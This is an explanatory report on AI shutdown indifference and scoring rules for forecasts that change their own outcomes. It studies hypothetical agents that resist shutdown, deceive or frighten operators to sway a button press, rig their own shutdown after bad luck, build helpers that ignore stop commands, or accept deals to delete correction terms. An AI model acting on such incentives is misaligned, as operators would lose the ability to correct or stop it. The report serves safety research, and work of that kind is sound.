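# Shutdown Indifference in AI Agents and Honest Forecasts from Experts Who Can Influence the Outcome

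## What do a forecaster who can change the outcome and an agent with an off switch have in common?

Shutdown indifference is a design goal in AI safety research. An agent is indifferent to shutdown if it carries out its task and has no reason to prevent its operator from switching it off or to cause the operator to do so. Statisticians and economists have long studied how to pay an expert so that the expert gives an honest forecast. This problem becomes much harder when the forecast can change the event, and that harder version shares much of its mathematics with the problem of shutdown indifference.

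*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast before deciding what to do with their deposits, and they withdraw their money if the predicted probability is high but leave it in the bank if it is low. A system rewarded for accuracy can therefore get more reward by influencing what depositors do.

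*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) illustrates the shutdown case with an agent on a small grid that earns its reward by reaching a target tile. The path to the target crosses a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere on the grid disables such requests. With no further rules, the agent does best by walking straight to the target and refusing any request. If the designer forbids refusals, the agent does best by detouring to press the button. If the designer instead rewards the agent for accepting shutdown, it does best by looping back over the tile to trigger a request that would not otherwise have come.

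In both cases, a designer gives an agent a reward that depends on an event the agent can influence, but the designer does not want the agent to steer that event.

### Paying for an honest forecast

The principal is the person or body that asks for a forecast or sets an agent's goal. A scoring rule is a formula for rewarding a forecaster based on the reported probabilities and the actual outcome. The quadratic rule, for instance, gives a report p the score S(p, i) = 2pᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ² when outcome i occurs, which is twice the probability reported for that outcome minus the sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities.

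Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain. An honest report scores 2 × 0.7 − (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.82 if it rains and 0.02 if it stays dry. More confident and less confident reports compare with it as follows.

| Reported chance of rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score, given a 70% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
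| 90% | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.50 |

Exaggerating the chance of rain raises the forecaster's reward if it rains, but this expected gain is smaller than the expected loss if it stays dry. Any report that differs from the forecaster's belief therefore lowers the expected reward. With two outcomes, it does so by twice the squared gap between report and belief, here 2 × 0.2² = 0.08.

A rule with this feature is strictly proper, which means that the forecaster's true belief is always the single best report, provided the report cannot affect the outcome. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) distinguishes such rules from merely proper ones, under which an honest report is best but others may tie with it. A flat fee is proper only in this weaker sense, and the principal learns nothing from a report made under it. The quadratic rule is one of many strictly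 proper rules. Another pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. With the sign reversed, this is the loss that developers use to train large language models.

The proviso about not affecting the outcome is important. The computer scientist John McCarthy published one of the founding papers on the subject in 1956, and in a later letter McCarthy (1981) described its first problem as how to pay a weatherman so that he will report his actual subjective probabilities. The proviso is easy to overlook in this example because forecasts don't affect the weather. The client in McCarthy's story does act on the forecast, but this changes only the client's own payoff. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that the 1956 paper nonetheless explicitly assumes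 that neither the forecaster nor the person who pays can influence the event. Most later work on scoring rules makes the same assumption without mentioning it.

A performative prediction is one that changes the probability of the event it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term in 2020, but *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces the idea back to Oskar Morgenstern in 1928 and to a debate, still active in the 1950s, about whether anyone can predict social events at all. Some performative predictions are self-fulfilling, such as a forecast of a bank's failure that causes a run on the bank. Others are self-defeating. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads governments to impose social distancing, so the cases do not rise.

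Strict properness does not prevent this problem, as the bank example shows. Under the quadratic rule, and with Oesterheld and colleagues' formula for how depositors respond to each possible forecast, the newspaper's system gets its highest expected score, 0.89, by forecasting a run with complete certainty (a new calculation for this comparison). The true probability of a run is then 94.6%. A forecast of 90%, one of three that would be exactly right once published, scores only 0.82. The highest-scoring forecast is therefore wrong by about five percentage points, and it is also the forecast that makes a run most likely. The system gains from a run only because a run that everyone expects is easy to predict; the payment rule does not otherwise reward runs.

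### The shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the word "corrigible" for an agent that accepts correction, including shutdown, and does not try to avoid it. An agent that maximises a utility function, a numerical measure of how good each outcome is, will usually achieve more by continuing to run, so it has an incentive to stay on more or less regardless of what the function measures.

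Their model has three steps. The agent takes an action. The programmers then press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally the agent acts again, and if the programmers have pressed the button, that last action should be to shut down. The programmers start with one utility function for ordinary work, which they do not fully trust, and another that rewards shutting down. The shutdown problem is to combine the two into a goal for a useful agent that meets five requirements:

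1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself or to get anyone else to press it.
4. The agent builds helpers and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its ordinary task.

The third requirement is needed because an agent that gains from shutdown and cannot reach its own shutdown button might do harm on purpose to frighten the programmers into pressing it. Without the fifth, an agent that does nothing except shut down on request would be a trivial solution, since it satisfies the other four. Similarly, requiring a scoring rule to be strictly proper, rather than just proper, rules out paying the forecaster a flat fee.

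Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all five requirements. They wanted a model small enough to reason about exactly, and did not expect engineers to attach literal buttons to real systems because of it. They also set a demanding standard: a solution should remove the agent's incentive to look for ways to deceive the programmers or tamper with the button. They rejected the obvious repair of adding penalties for such behaviour, because the agent would still gain by finding something the penalties' wording did not cover. The programmers would then be running a system that searched for ways to defeat them, and relying on that search to fail.

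### How the two sides correspond

| Forecasting | Shutdown |
|---|---|
| Report | Action taken before the press |
| Outcome of the event | Whether the operator presses the button |
| Score | Utility |
| Principal | Operator |

One calculation underlies the table. Suppose an event has probability q, and the agent receives V₁ if it happens and V₀ if it does not. The agent's expected payoff is qV₁ + (1 − q)V₀. If the agent raises q by one percentage point and nothing else changes, its expected payoff changes by (V₁ − V₀)/100. The difference V₁ − V₀ is the agent's stake in the event.

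Under the quadratic rule, the weather forecaster who reports a chance r of rain has a stake in rain of 4r − 2. The stake is 0.80 after a report of 70%, 1.60 after a report of 90%, and zero only after a report of 50%. These stakes are harmless because the forecaster cannot change the weather. The newspaper's system has the same kind of stake and can act on it.

An agent that gets 10 units of utility from finishing its work and none from being shut down has a stake of −10 in the off switch being pressed. It would give up as much as one unit to lower the chance of a press by ten percentage points. If the designer raises the reward for shutting down to 20, the stake becomes +10 and the agent gains by provoking a press. Soares and colleagues prove that, in their model, the agent resists shutdown when the reward for it is too low and provokes it when the reward is too high. Utility indifference,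 first proposed in Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), adds a compensating term that brings the stake to zero.

In both literatures, the agent knows more than the people who design its incentives. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that the expert knows how each possible report would change the outcome and that the principal does not. The agent in the shutdown model likewise has a probability, for each action available to it, that the off switch will be pressed. Designers therefore cannot rely on identifying the manipulative choice and forbidding it, so they need a reward rule that works whatever effect the agent's choice has.

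The analogy is imperfect. A forecaster's report affects the world only through the people who read it, while an agent's action might cut a wire, mislead a programmer or build another machine. The agent also acts again after its off switch is pressed, whereas the forecaster is done after submitting the report.

Influence is not always a fault. Heitzig observes that people consult a forecaster in order to be influenced by the answer, and sees the danger in the forecaster's freedom to choose among several answers that would each come true. Similarly, Soares and colleagues mention an agent that takes extra trouble to make its helpers corrigible, which reassures the programmers and so makes them less likely to press the shutdown button, but nobody would call that manipulation. In both cases, designers object to the agent choosing what to do because of its effect on the event, whether that is the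 forecast outcome or the button press.

A forecaster must predict the event accurately, but a shutdown agent only has to leave the button alone and stop when told. If it does both, the operator loses nothing even when the agent is badly wrong about how likely the button is to be pressed. The operator can therefore use a payment that is the same whether or not the button is pressed, whereas a principal who pays a forecaster the same amount whatever happens buys no information. This gives the designer of a shutdown agent options that the designer of a scoring rule lacks, and it is the main reason to expect that some impossibility results about forecasting will not carry over to shutdown.

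### Earlier links between the two fields

Stuart Armstrong has worked on both problems. He wrote the 2010 paper, co-wrote *Corrigibility*, and published two papers with Xavier O'Rourke in 2017. One of the 2017 papers, *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, comes closest to a general statement of the common aim, which is to let a reward depend on an event, such as the agent being switched off, without motivating the agent to manipulate the event's probability. In the paper's running example, a robot at a concert venue is supposed to give wristbands only to adults at the door, but it later earns reward for selling drinks to anyone who wears one, so it gives everybody a wristband.

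Their paper also defines an event as unriggable if its probability is the same whatever policy the agent follows. In these terms, McCarthy assumed that the weather is unriggable for the weatherman, while the shutdown problem arises when the agent can rig the button press.

The companion paper is about oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose rewarding an oracle by a proper scoring rule only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, credits them with first raising the problem of performative prediction for oracles. Users do not always want an oracle's predictions to come true. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that answers to a question about future risks should be self-negating, because a warning is meant to make people act.

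Hudson has since connected the two problems most explicitly. The 2024 paper proves that when experts' forecasts guide a choice between actions, scoring the experts against one another removes their incentive to sway that choice. The 2026 paper on corrigible goals rewards an agent according to a prediction of how well each action would turn out if the agent refused all updates. This brings the forecasting problem into the shutdown design, because the component that makes the predictions might distort them so that the agent picks actions whose results are easier to predict. Hudson cites an impossibility theorem by Othman and Sandholm (2010) for this danger and applies the remedy from the 2024 paper, which is to make two predictors compete.

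Those works connect the fields at particular points. This report's own derivations use the stake as a common measure and check individual shutdown designs against the forecasting theorems. They assume an agent that maximises its expected payoff and knows how its choices shift the probability of the event. Any stronger assumption is stated at the step that needs it.

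## How does utility indifference work, and where does it fail?

Armstrong's 2010 proposal starts with an AI system whose motives nobody fully understands. A person sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the system at the first sign that it is turning against people. Armstrong points out that the explosives would hardly deter a very capable system, because it would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. But if the system valued its own destruction exactly as highly as a successful defection, this extra step would only make its plan more likely to fail, so it would leave the detonator alone.

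Armstrong gets this result by editing the system's utility function u, without needing to understand it. The edit concerns a single chance event X, which comes out as 1 or 0, and the designers arrange for the explosives to go off if X = 1. Take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to X. Let U₁ be their average utility where X = 1, and U₀ their average utility where X = 0. The corrected utility v equals u wherever X = 0, and wherever X = 1 it is

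v = u − U₁ + U₀

If U₀ is 10 and U₁ is 2, the correction adds 8 to every world where X = 1, so both groups average 10. A world that was 3 units better than another in its group is still 3 units better. Armstrong proves that an agent maximising v makes the same decisions before X regardless of the probability that X = 1.

Armstrong recommends using a quantum measurement for X or, failing that, a coin toss in a chaotic environment. The probability then stays constant, and the agent can't work out in advance that X = 0 is impossible. If it did, the formula would break down because U₀ would be an average over no worlds. An operator's decision to press a button lacks both safeguards, since the agent may be able to influence it or predict it with certainty.

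### Why a fixed reward for shutting down fails

Soares and colleagues replace the chance event with the operator's button. Let a₁ be the agent's first action, taken before any press. Let U_N be the utility function for ordinary work and U_S the one for shutdown, which assigns a fixed value c to shutting down and less to anything else. The simplest way to combine the two functions is to use U_S if the operator presses the button and U_N otherwise.

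The size of c determines whether the agent gains by influencing the programmers. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary work is worth 10 and that the programmers press the button half the time. An agent that does nothing to influence them has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c. If it deceives them, the value of its work falls to 9 and the chance of a press falls to 10%, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c. This is better than doing nothing if c is below 7.75. If it alarms them instead, the value of its work also falls to 9, but the chance of a press rises to 90%, so its expected utility is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c. This is better than doing nothing if c is above 10.25.

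Soares and colleagues prove in their first two theorems that such thresholds exist for any action that gives up some ordinary value to make a press of the shutdown button less or more likely.

Any c between 7.75 and 10.25 is safe in this example, but the safe range shrinks as the agent loses less by manipulating. If it loses 0.1 units instead of 1, the range is only 9.775 to 10.025. The right value of c also changes while the agent is running. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out indifferent to shutdown and then wins the lottery, which gives it a reason to prevent shutdown. A heavy loss would give it a reason to cause shutdown.

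*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates an all-knowing agent that runs a car factory. The agent earns 2 points for each petrol car until the public presses a button to end petrol production. After the press, it loses 2 points for each petrol car, so it switches to electric cars. In any time step, the agent can give up a tenth of its output to lobby for an earlier or later press. When electric cars made after the press earned 1.5 points each, the agent spent five steps lobbying for a delay. When they earned 2.5 points, it spent two steps lobbying for an earlier press. It refrained from lobbying only when they earned exactly 2 points.

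### The compensating term

Soares and colleagues therefore let the payment for shutting down depend on what the agent has already done. If there is no press, the agent's utility is U_N. If there is one, its utility is U_S + f(a₁), where

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

E[U_N | no press; a₁] is the average of U_N over the cases where the agent takes action a₁ and no press follows. This part of f makes up for the utility the agent loses when a press stops its ordinary work. The other part subtracts the utility the agent expects from shutting down.

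The agent still obeys the button. Once it sees a press, its first action is in the past and f(a₁) is a constant, so its best second action is whichever one U_S ranks highest. Its expected utility when it chooses the first action follows in three steps:

1. If there is no press, the agent's utility is U_N, and it expects E[U_N | no press; a₁].
2. If there is a press, it expects E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁). Writing out f cancels the two U_S terms, which again leaves E[U_N | no press; a₁].
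3. Let q be the probability of a press after a₁. The agent expects the same amount with probability q and with probability 1 − q, so its overall expected utility is E[U_N | no press; a₁].

This is their Theorem 4. For any first action, the agent's expected value is now the same whether or not someone presses the button, so it will not give up any of that value to change q. Until it sees a press, it behaves exactly like an agent that maximises U_N and is certain that nobody will press the button.

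### Managing the news

The probability q has dropped out, but the expectation is still conditioned on "no press", and the agent's first action can change which cases satisfy that condition. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss. U_N assigns 10 to heads and 0 to tails. The agent can either watch the coin or build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

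If the agent watches, a press is independent of the coin. Half of the cases without a press are heads and half are tails, so watching is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If the agent builds the arm, tails always leads to a press, so every case without a press is heads, and building the arm is worth 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, because doing so removes tails from the conditional expectation.

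The arm does nothing to the coin, so the extra 5 units must come from the compensation, as the payments in each case show.

| First action | Agent's utility on heads | Agent's utility on tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch (nobody presses) | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Build the arm | 10 | 10, after a press | 10 |

The compensation is supposed to replace what the agent would have received without a press. The formula estimates this from the cases with no press, and with the arm in place, the coin lands heads in all of them. After tails, the agent would have received nothing without a press, so the compensation is 10 too high.

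The arm does not have to be reliable. If it works with probability r when the coin lands tails, building it is worth 10/(2 − r), so an arm that fails one time in five is still worth about 8.3. The incentive is stronger when good outcomes are rare. If heads came up only once in a thousand times, watching would be worth 0.01 and a reliable arm would still be worth 10, even though it would shut the agent down the other 999 times. Both calculations are new and use the same formula. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent could take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

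They call this "managing the news", a phrase the philosopher David Lewis used in 1981 to criticise evidential decision theory. That theory judges an action by how good the world is likely to be given that one takes it, even if the action does not cause the good result. Here, the agent treats a commitment to press the button after bad luck as if it prevented the bad luck.

The arm violates the requirement that the agent not cause a press, and the same reasoning also leads the agent to prevent presses. If somebody else had built an arm that pressed the button on heads, the cases without a press would all be tails, and the agent would remove the arm to raise its expected utility from 0 to 5. The programmers might have the same effect as an arm. If they tend to shut the agent down whenever it gets what it regards as very good news, it has a reason to change that tendency. The agent might also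 commit itself to doing damage after any disappointment, so that the programmers press the button.

A bet with a refund clause also lets the bettor ignore the cases in which the bet is refunded. Soares and colleagues suggested replacing the conditional expectation with some form of counterfactual reasoning. Causal indifference is a development of this idea in which we imagine that the button is set from outside.

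### Why the agent does not keep itself or its successors stoppable

Soares and colleagues found a second failure, which they thought would be harder to fix. They describe an agent that is starting a construction project and must write the software for its heavy machinery. It can make the machines stop safely when someone presses the shutdown button, but this takes a little extra work. The table gives illustrative figures for designs with and without the safe stop.

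| | Machines ignore the button | Machines obey the button |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value (U_N) without a press | 100 | 99.99 |
| Shutdown value (U_S) after a press | −1,000 | 0 |
| Compensation f | 1,100 | 99.99 |
| Agent's utility after a press | 100 | 99.99 |

The agent builds the machines that ignore the button. Their failure to stop lowers U_S by 1,000 units, but f subtracts the agent's expected U_S, and subtracting a negative number cancels the loss completely. By Theorem 6, whatever the figures, the agent always prefers the design with the higher ordinary value, however small its advantage and however much harm it would do after the button is pressed.

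The difficulty arises partly because two of the five requirements conflict. If an agent pursues its ordinary task exactly as a pure U_N maximiser would, it must also take the extra 0.01 units. Yet Soares and colleagues did not want to require an agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else, because it might then use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines a cruder form of indifference, for agents that learn their goals from people. When the agent shuts down, it receives the reward it would expect from the button state onward. It may still have a reason to avoid that state, or to turn itself into an agent with no button. A small penalty for avoiding the button made the agent accept shutdown in one example, but Carey found the arrangement brittle, and it too failed to preserve shutdown in subagents.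 Carey suggests giving the agent the reward it would expect from avoiding shutdown.

### Calculating the compensation when the change comes

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, extends indifference from shutdown to any replacement of one utility function, u, by another, v. The signal to change travels along a wire, and a random event on the way almost always lets it through but has a tiny chance of blocking it for good. Once the signal gets through, the agent's utility becomes

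v − E(v | signal passes) + E(u | signal blocked)

plus a constant left over from earlier changes. Armstrong proves that the agent acts purely to maximise u before the change and purely to maximise v after it, and that it gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. The proof requires bounded utilities, or at least an agent that can produce only a bounded amount of utility.

This version removes the reward for building the arm, as long as the agent has seen how the coin landed by the time the change comes (a new derivation). A random block in the wire carries no information about the coin. If the arm sends the signal after tails, the formula uses what the agent would have earned if the coin had landed tails and the wire had blocked the signal, which is zero. Building the arm is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching.

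The agent still plans as though its utility function will never change. Suppose it can gain 3 units of u now or 4 units later, but by then it will have switched from maximizing u to maximizing v. Armstrong shows that the agent waits, so it gains neither the 3 units nor the 4.

The second failure also remains. Armstrong proves that the agent is indifferent between actions that affect only how much v it will later achieve. This removes a reason to interfere with the change, but it also means that the agent would ruin its prospects under v for a tiny gain in u. Armstrong calls this "a feature of the setup, not a bug" but accepts that it may be undesirable. Soares and colleagues, writing in the same year, say that Armstrong's version avoids the construction-machinery failure but still makes agents act on what amount to false beliefs and take bad gambles. Armstrong's more cautious view, which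 the indifference proof supports, is that the agent might not preserve the machinery that updates its values and might create subagents without it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) prove that an agent that receives a fixed reward whenever some event occurs behaves exactly like an agent that believes the event is impossible, provided that the event is unriggable, meaning outside the agent's influence. A button press is usually riggable, and the coin example shows what can happen when an agent can bring about an event that it treats as impossible.

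Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore look for ways to replace riggable events with unriggable ones. In their concert example, the robot expects about 0.50 units of reward per customer if it gives wristbands only to people who look like adults, and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone. One remedy bases the reward for selling drinks on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everybody's ID. The robot cannot change that answer, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. They warn that this method does not work well when people want to use the event to control the agent. With an off switch, the agent would respond to whether the operator would have pressed it under some default policy, rather than whether the operator has actually pressed it.

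Another of their methods handles a planned change from reward R to reward R′. Right after the change, the agent receives a corrective reward equal to the most it could still have expected under R, minus what it now expects under R′. They prove that the agent behaves optimally for R before the change and for R′ afterwards. The theorem takes the time of the change as given and assumes that the agent has a true model of the world.

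Armstrong and O'Rourke note that this arrangement is unstable, because an agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the corrective reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value expected under R′, so that the agent has some reason to keep the mechanism. But if the agent can influence whether the change happens, the remainder gives it a small stake in the change, which indifference was meant to remove.

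### Holtman's balancing term

Holtman also calculates the compensation at the moment of the press, using the actual state of the world at that point:

f_c = V(R_N) − V(R_S)

Here V(R_N) is the reward that an agent pursuing only ordinary work could expect from that state onwards, and V(R_S) is the reward that an agent pursuing only the shutdown goal could expect. Nobody has to know these values beforehand, because the agent calculates them itself.

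The formula does not condition on the button not being pressed, so it avoids the division by zero that Armstrong worried about in 2010. In the car factory, the agent can foresee the button press with certainty, so an average over cases without a press is undefined. When Holtman tried the term from Soares and colleagues with zero in place of the undefined values, the agent lobbied. With f_c, it did not lobby at any of the five levels of lobbying power tested.

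Holtman also simulated a version of the coin example. The agent can gamble to double its car production for one step, but if it loses, it produces nothing and a small arm presses the button. With the term from Soares and colleagues, the agent gambled at every chance of winning Holtman tried, from 30% to 70%. With f_c, it judged the gamble by the odds alone, so it declined at 30% and 40%, was indifferent at 50%, and gambled at 60% and 70%.

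When the agent does gamble, it still builds the arm and so causes a press after a loss. In the simulation, the arm comes with the gamble and uses no extra resources. Holtman replies that the agent would not build the arm if doing so used up resources and the agent could take the same gamble without it. Indifference only removes the reason to tamper with the button, so even a small benefit can bring tampering back. In another simulation, the agent left the button alone when tampering cut that step's production by 1%, but pressed or disabled it when tampering raised production by 1%.

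Designers therefore have to make tampering hard. Holtman suggests an operations centre that keeps sending the agent cryptographically signed permission to continue. The operators press the "button" by stopping these messages, and the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key to disable it.

Holtman proves that the agent acts like an ordinary R_N agent before the press and like an R_S agent after it, under three conditions:

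- The agent's chosen actions always leave its reward function intact.
- The rewards themselves do not depend on which reward function the agent is running.
- Nothing else in the world depends on which reward function the agent is running.

The proof does not by itself guarantee that the agent leaves the button alone. Holtman also relies on two conditions, that tampering with the button reduces the agent's reward and that the ordinary reward gives the agent no separate reason to press or disable it.

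Holtman argues that the negative result of Soares and colleagues on preserving shutdown behaviour comes partly from their model, which puts the utility function outside the world, where nothing can damage it. An agent in such a model has no reason to protect its utility function. Holtman puts the reward function inside the world, where the agent or anyone else might alter it, and proves that the agent then has a reason to protect the part that governs shutdown.

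This is because f_c deducts what an agent with the correct shutdown goal would earn under R_S, even if the actual agent would earn less. Suppose ordinary work is worth 100 after the press and an agent with the correct goal would earn 20 under R_S. An intact agent gets 20 + 100 − 20 = 100. An agent that has altered its shutdown goal so that it will earn only 5 under R_S gets 5 + 100 − 20 = 85. The term from Soares and colleagues would deduct only 5, so the altered agent would still get 100 and lose nothing by the change.

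This protects the shutdown goal but not the equipment needed to carry it out. In one run, the agent refused to give up a single petrol car to prevent a later breakdown of electric-car production, because electric cars matter only after the button is pressed. Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 points that applies whenever an agent devoted to the shutdown goal could no longer expect a set minimum reward. The agent then prevented the breakdown. It also chose the helper it could stop when offered two equally expensive ones for a second petrol-car line, whereas without the penalty it was indifferent.

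However, the penalty does not apply to a helper that makes only petrol engines, because R_S counts only finished cars. Soares and colleagues had rejected penalties for manipulation because of gaps like this. To close the gap, Holtman relies on an expectation that capable agents will generally prefer helpers they can stop and redirect. That may well be true, but the proof does not establish it.

Holtman also tried applying only 90% of the correction, without the penalty. The agent then chose the stoppable helper, but it lobbied a little to delay the press. After a press, the agent receives 90% of the value of ordinary work plus 10% of the value of the shutdown goal. That 10% gives it a reason to stay able to shut down well, but its totals with and without a press no longer match, so it again cares whether the press happens. The slightly reduced deduction proposed by Armstrong and O'Rourke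 involves the same trade-off.

Two other tests show what happens when the conditions of the proof fail. In one, an outsider offers the agent petrol cars in return for deleting its correction term, and the agent accepts once the offer reaches six cars. With a penalty of 10,000 points for changing its reward function, the agent still accepts, but only once the offer reaches about 5,000 cars.

In the other test, the agent builds a factory device that detects which reward function the agent is running and would slow electric-car production if that were R_S alone. The agent never runs R_S alone, so its real output does not suffer, but the device lowers the hypothetical earnings that f_c deducts. The agent then gains from a button press and lobbies for an early one. Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage and gives a revised term that prevents it, leaving only the condition that the agent keeps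 its reward function intact.

Indifference also makes the agent plan badly. Holtman's agent correctly predicted that the button would be pressed after the sixth step, yet it would spend that step upgrading a petrol line it would never use.

### Replies since 2025

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and two co-authors wrote the 2015 paper, still regards the problem as unsolved. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025) explains why. Rescaling the two utilities to match works only until the next setback makes shutdown the better option. The next fix amounts to making the agent believe that nobody can press the button, and the agent then terrifies its user after each setback.

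This second objection holds against the conditional term but not against compensation calculated from the actual state when the button is pressed. After a setback, that compensation matches only the value of the agent's reduced prospects, so the agent gains nothing by linking setbacks to presses. The institute also wants the agent to install the same button on every robot it builds, and Holtman's design still depends on an assumption for this. Some commenters on the post object to the model itself, because neither people nor language models behave much like expected-utility maximisers.

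Hudson criticises Holtman's approach for a problem similar to one in earlier designs, which work only if the description of the world leaves out the agent or its shutdown signals. The criticism applies only loosely, because Holtman's model includes the agent's reward function. The closest match to the problem is the condition that nothing in the world reacts to which reward function the agent is running, and the revised term removes that condition.

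*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks several utilities in strict order instead of balancing them. The ordinary task comes last, so no gain in the task can make up for a loss in anything ranked above it. Within a single step, the resulting agent provably leaves its predicted chance of a successful shutdown unchanged and does its task as well as it can within that limit. This avoids the trade in the construction example, where the agent gave up a safe shutdown for 0.01 units. But strict priority comes close to preserving shutdown no matter what else is lost, which Soares and colleagues warned against.

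*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) instead drops the rule against causing shutdown requests, on the grounds that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may be right to encourage its own shutdown. Building an arm that presses the button on tails no longer breaks the requirements in itself, but removing an arm that presses it on heads still does, because the agent must not prevent shutdown requests in the circumstances where the designer wants them to work.

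## Can any scoring rule reward accuracy without giving the forecaster a stake in the event?

Utility indifference has no direct counterpart in forecasting, because a flat fee gives the expert no incentive to forecast accurately. No strictly proper scoring rule can pay less for inaccurate forecasts while paying the same for all accurate ones, whether the event is likely, unlikely or a toss-up. The reason for this also limits what a designer can do about an off switch.

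### Why some accurate forecasts earn more than others

Let q be the forecaster's true belief that the event will happen, and let G(q) be the expected score for reporting that belief honestly. Gneiting and Raftery prove that a scoring rule is strictly proper if and only if G is strictly convex. A strictly convex curve bends upwards everywhere, so a straight line between any two of its points lies above the curve.

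Half of the proof follows from plotting the expected score against q. If the forecaster reports 70%, the rule gives one score if the event happens and another if it doesn't, so the expected score is a straight line in q. Every other report has its own line. Under a proper rule, an honest report has the highest expected score of any report at that belief, so G is the upper edge of all these lines. The upper edge of a set of straight lines can bend upwards but never downwards, so G is convex. If the rule is strictly proper, no report is best for two different beliefs, so no stretch of G is straight.

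The other half of the proof works backwards from the curve. Anyone who draws a strictly convex curve can read a strictly proper rule off its tangents. If the forecaster reports p, the expected score is

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p)

where g(p) is the slope of the curve at p. This slope is also the difference between the score if the event happens and the score if it doesn't, which is the forecaster's stake. Under the quadratic rule, G(q) = q² + (1 − q)², and the slope is 4q − 2, the same stake that the weather forecaster had. G is 1 when the forecaster is certain either way, 0.58 at 70% and 0.5 at even odds. An honest forecaster who can turn a toss-up into a certainty therefore doubles its expected score.

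A commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, the 2022 post on which Oesterheld and colleagues based their paper, asked whether someone could design a rule for which this curve is flat. The theorem shows that such a rule would pay the same flat fee for every report short of complete certainty, because the tangents of a flat curve are all the same horizontal line.

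A separate bonus or fine for one of the outcomes doesn't flatten the curve either. Under the quadratic rule, a fine of 0.80 whenever the event happens would cancel the stake of a forecaster who reports 70%, but leave a stake of −0.80 at a report of 50% and +0.80 at 90%. The fine adds a straight line to G, which tilts the curve without removing its bend. The principal would have to know the right forecast already to choose the right fine.

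The post also shows that when several forecasts would each come true, a forecaster scored by a rule that treats the two outcomes symmetrically does best by choosing the most extreme one. The principal can instead use a rule built on G(q) = q², which always favours the forecast that makes the event most likely, or one built on (1 − q)², which always favours the forecast that makes it least likely. No strictly proper rule makes the forecaster indifferent among all such forecasts.

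*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) notes that the classic characterisation assumes a risk-neutral forecaster. Risk aversion changes which payments make a forecaster honest. But any payment scheme that makes honesty the single best policy for a risk-averse forecaster still gives them a stake in the event, because the straight-line argument applies to their utility from the payments instead of the payments themselves.

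### When exaggeration pays

Suppose a principal publishes a forecast, and each extra percentage point in it raises the true probability of the event by 0.3 points. Suppose also that a published forecast of 70% would be exactly right, so 70% is the only fixed point. After a forecast of p, the true probability is 0.70 + 0.3(p − 0.70). The table shows how the quadratic rule scores some possible reports.

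| Report | True probability afterwards | Score for an accurate forecast of that probability | Loss from inaccuracy | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67.0% | 0.558 | 0.010 | 0.548 |
| 70% | 70.0% | 0.580 | 0 | 0.580 |
| 80% | 73.0% | 0.606 | 0.010 | 0.596 |
| 85% | 74.5% | 0.620 | 0.022 | 0.598 |
| 90% | 76.0% | 0.635 | 0.039 | 0.596 |
| 100% | 79.0% | 0.668 | 0.088 | 0.580 |

The forecaster's best report is 85%, which makes the true probability 74.5%. This report overstates the probability by 10.5 points and makes the event 4.5 points more likely than an honest report of 70% would. Every report between 70% and 100% has a higher expected score than the honest one.

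A small exaggeration shows why. At an honest 70%, the forecaster's stake is 0.80. If it reports 71%, the event becomes 0.3 percentage points more likely, which adds about 0.0024 to its expected score. The report is now 0.7 percentage points too high, but the quadratic rule subtracts only twice the square of that gap, or about 0.0001. Other smooth rules have the same weakness, because a very small error barely lowers the expected score, while the gain is proportional to the forecaster's influence on the event.

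The 2022 post compares the forecaster to a trader who holds many securities that each pay a dollar if a candidate wins. If buying one more also makes the win more likely, the trader may overpay slightly for it because the purchase makes the others more valuable.

Exaggerating raises the forecaster's expected score here because people follow the forecast. If they reacted against it, so that each extra percentage point in the forecast lowered the true probability by 0.3 points, the same forecaster would understate the event. Its best report would be 66.25%, which would make the true probability about 71.1%. In both cases the forecaster pushes the event's probability further from even odds.

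### How far the best report strays

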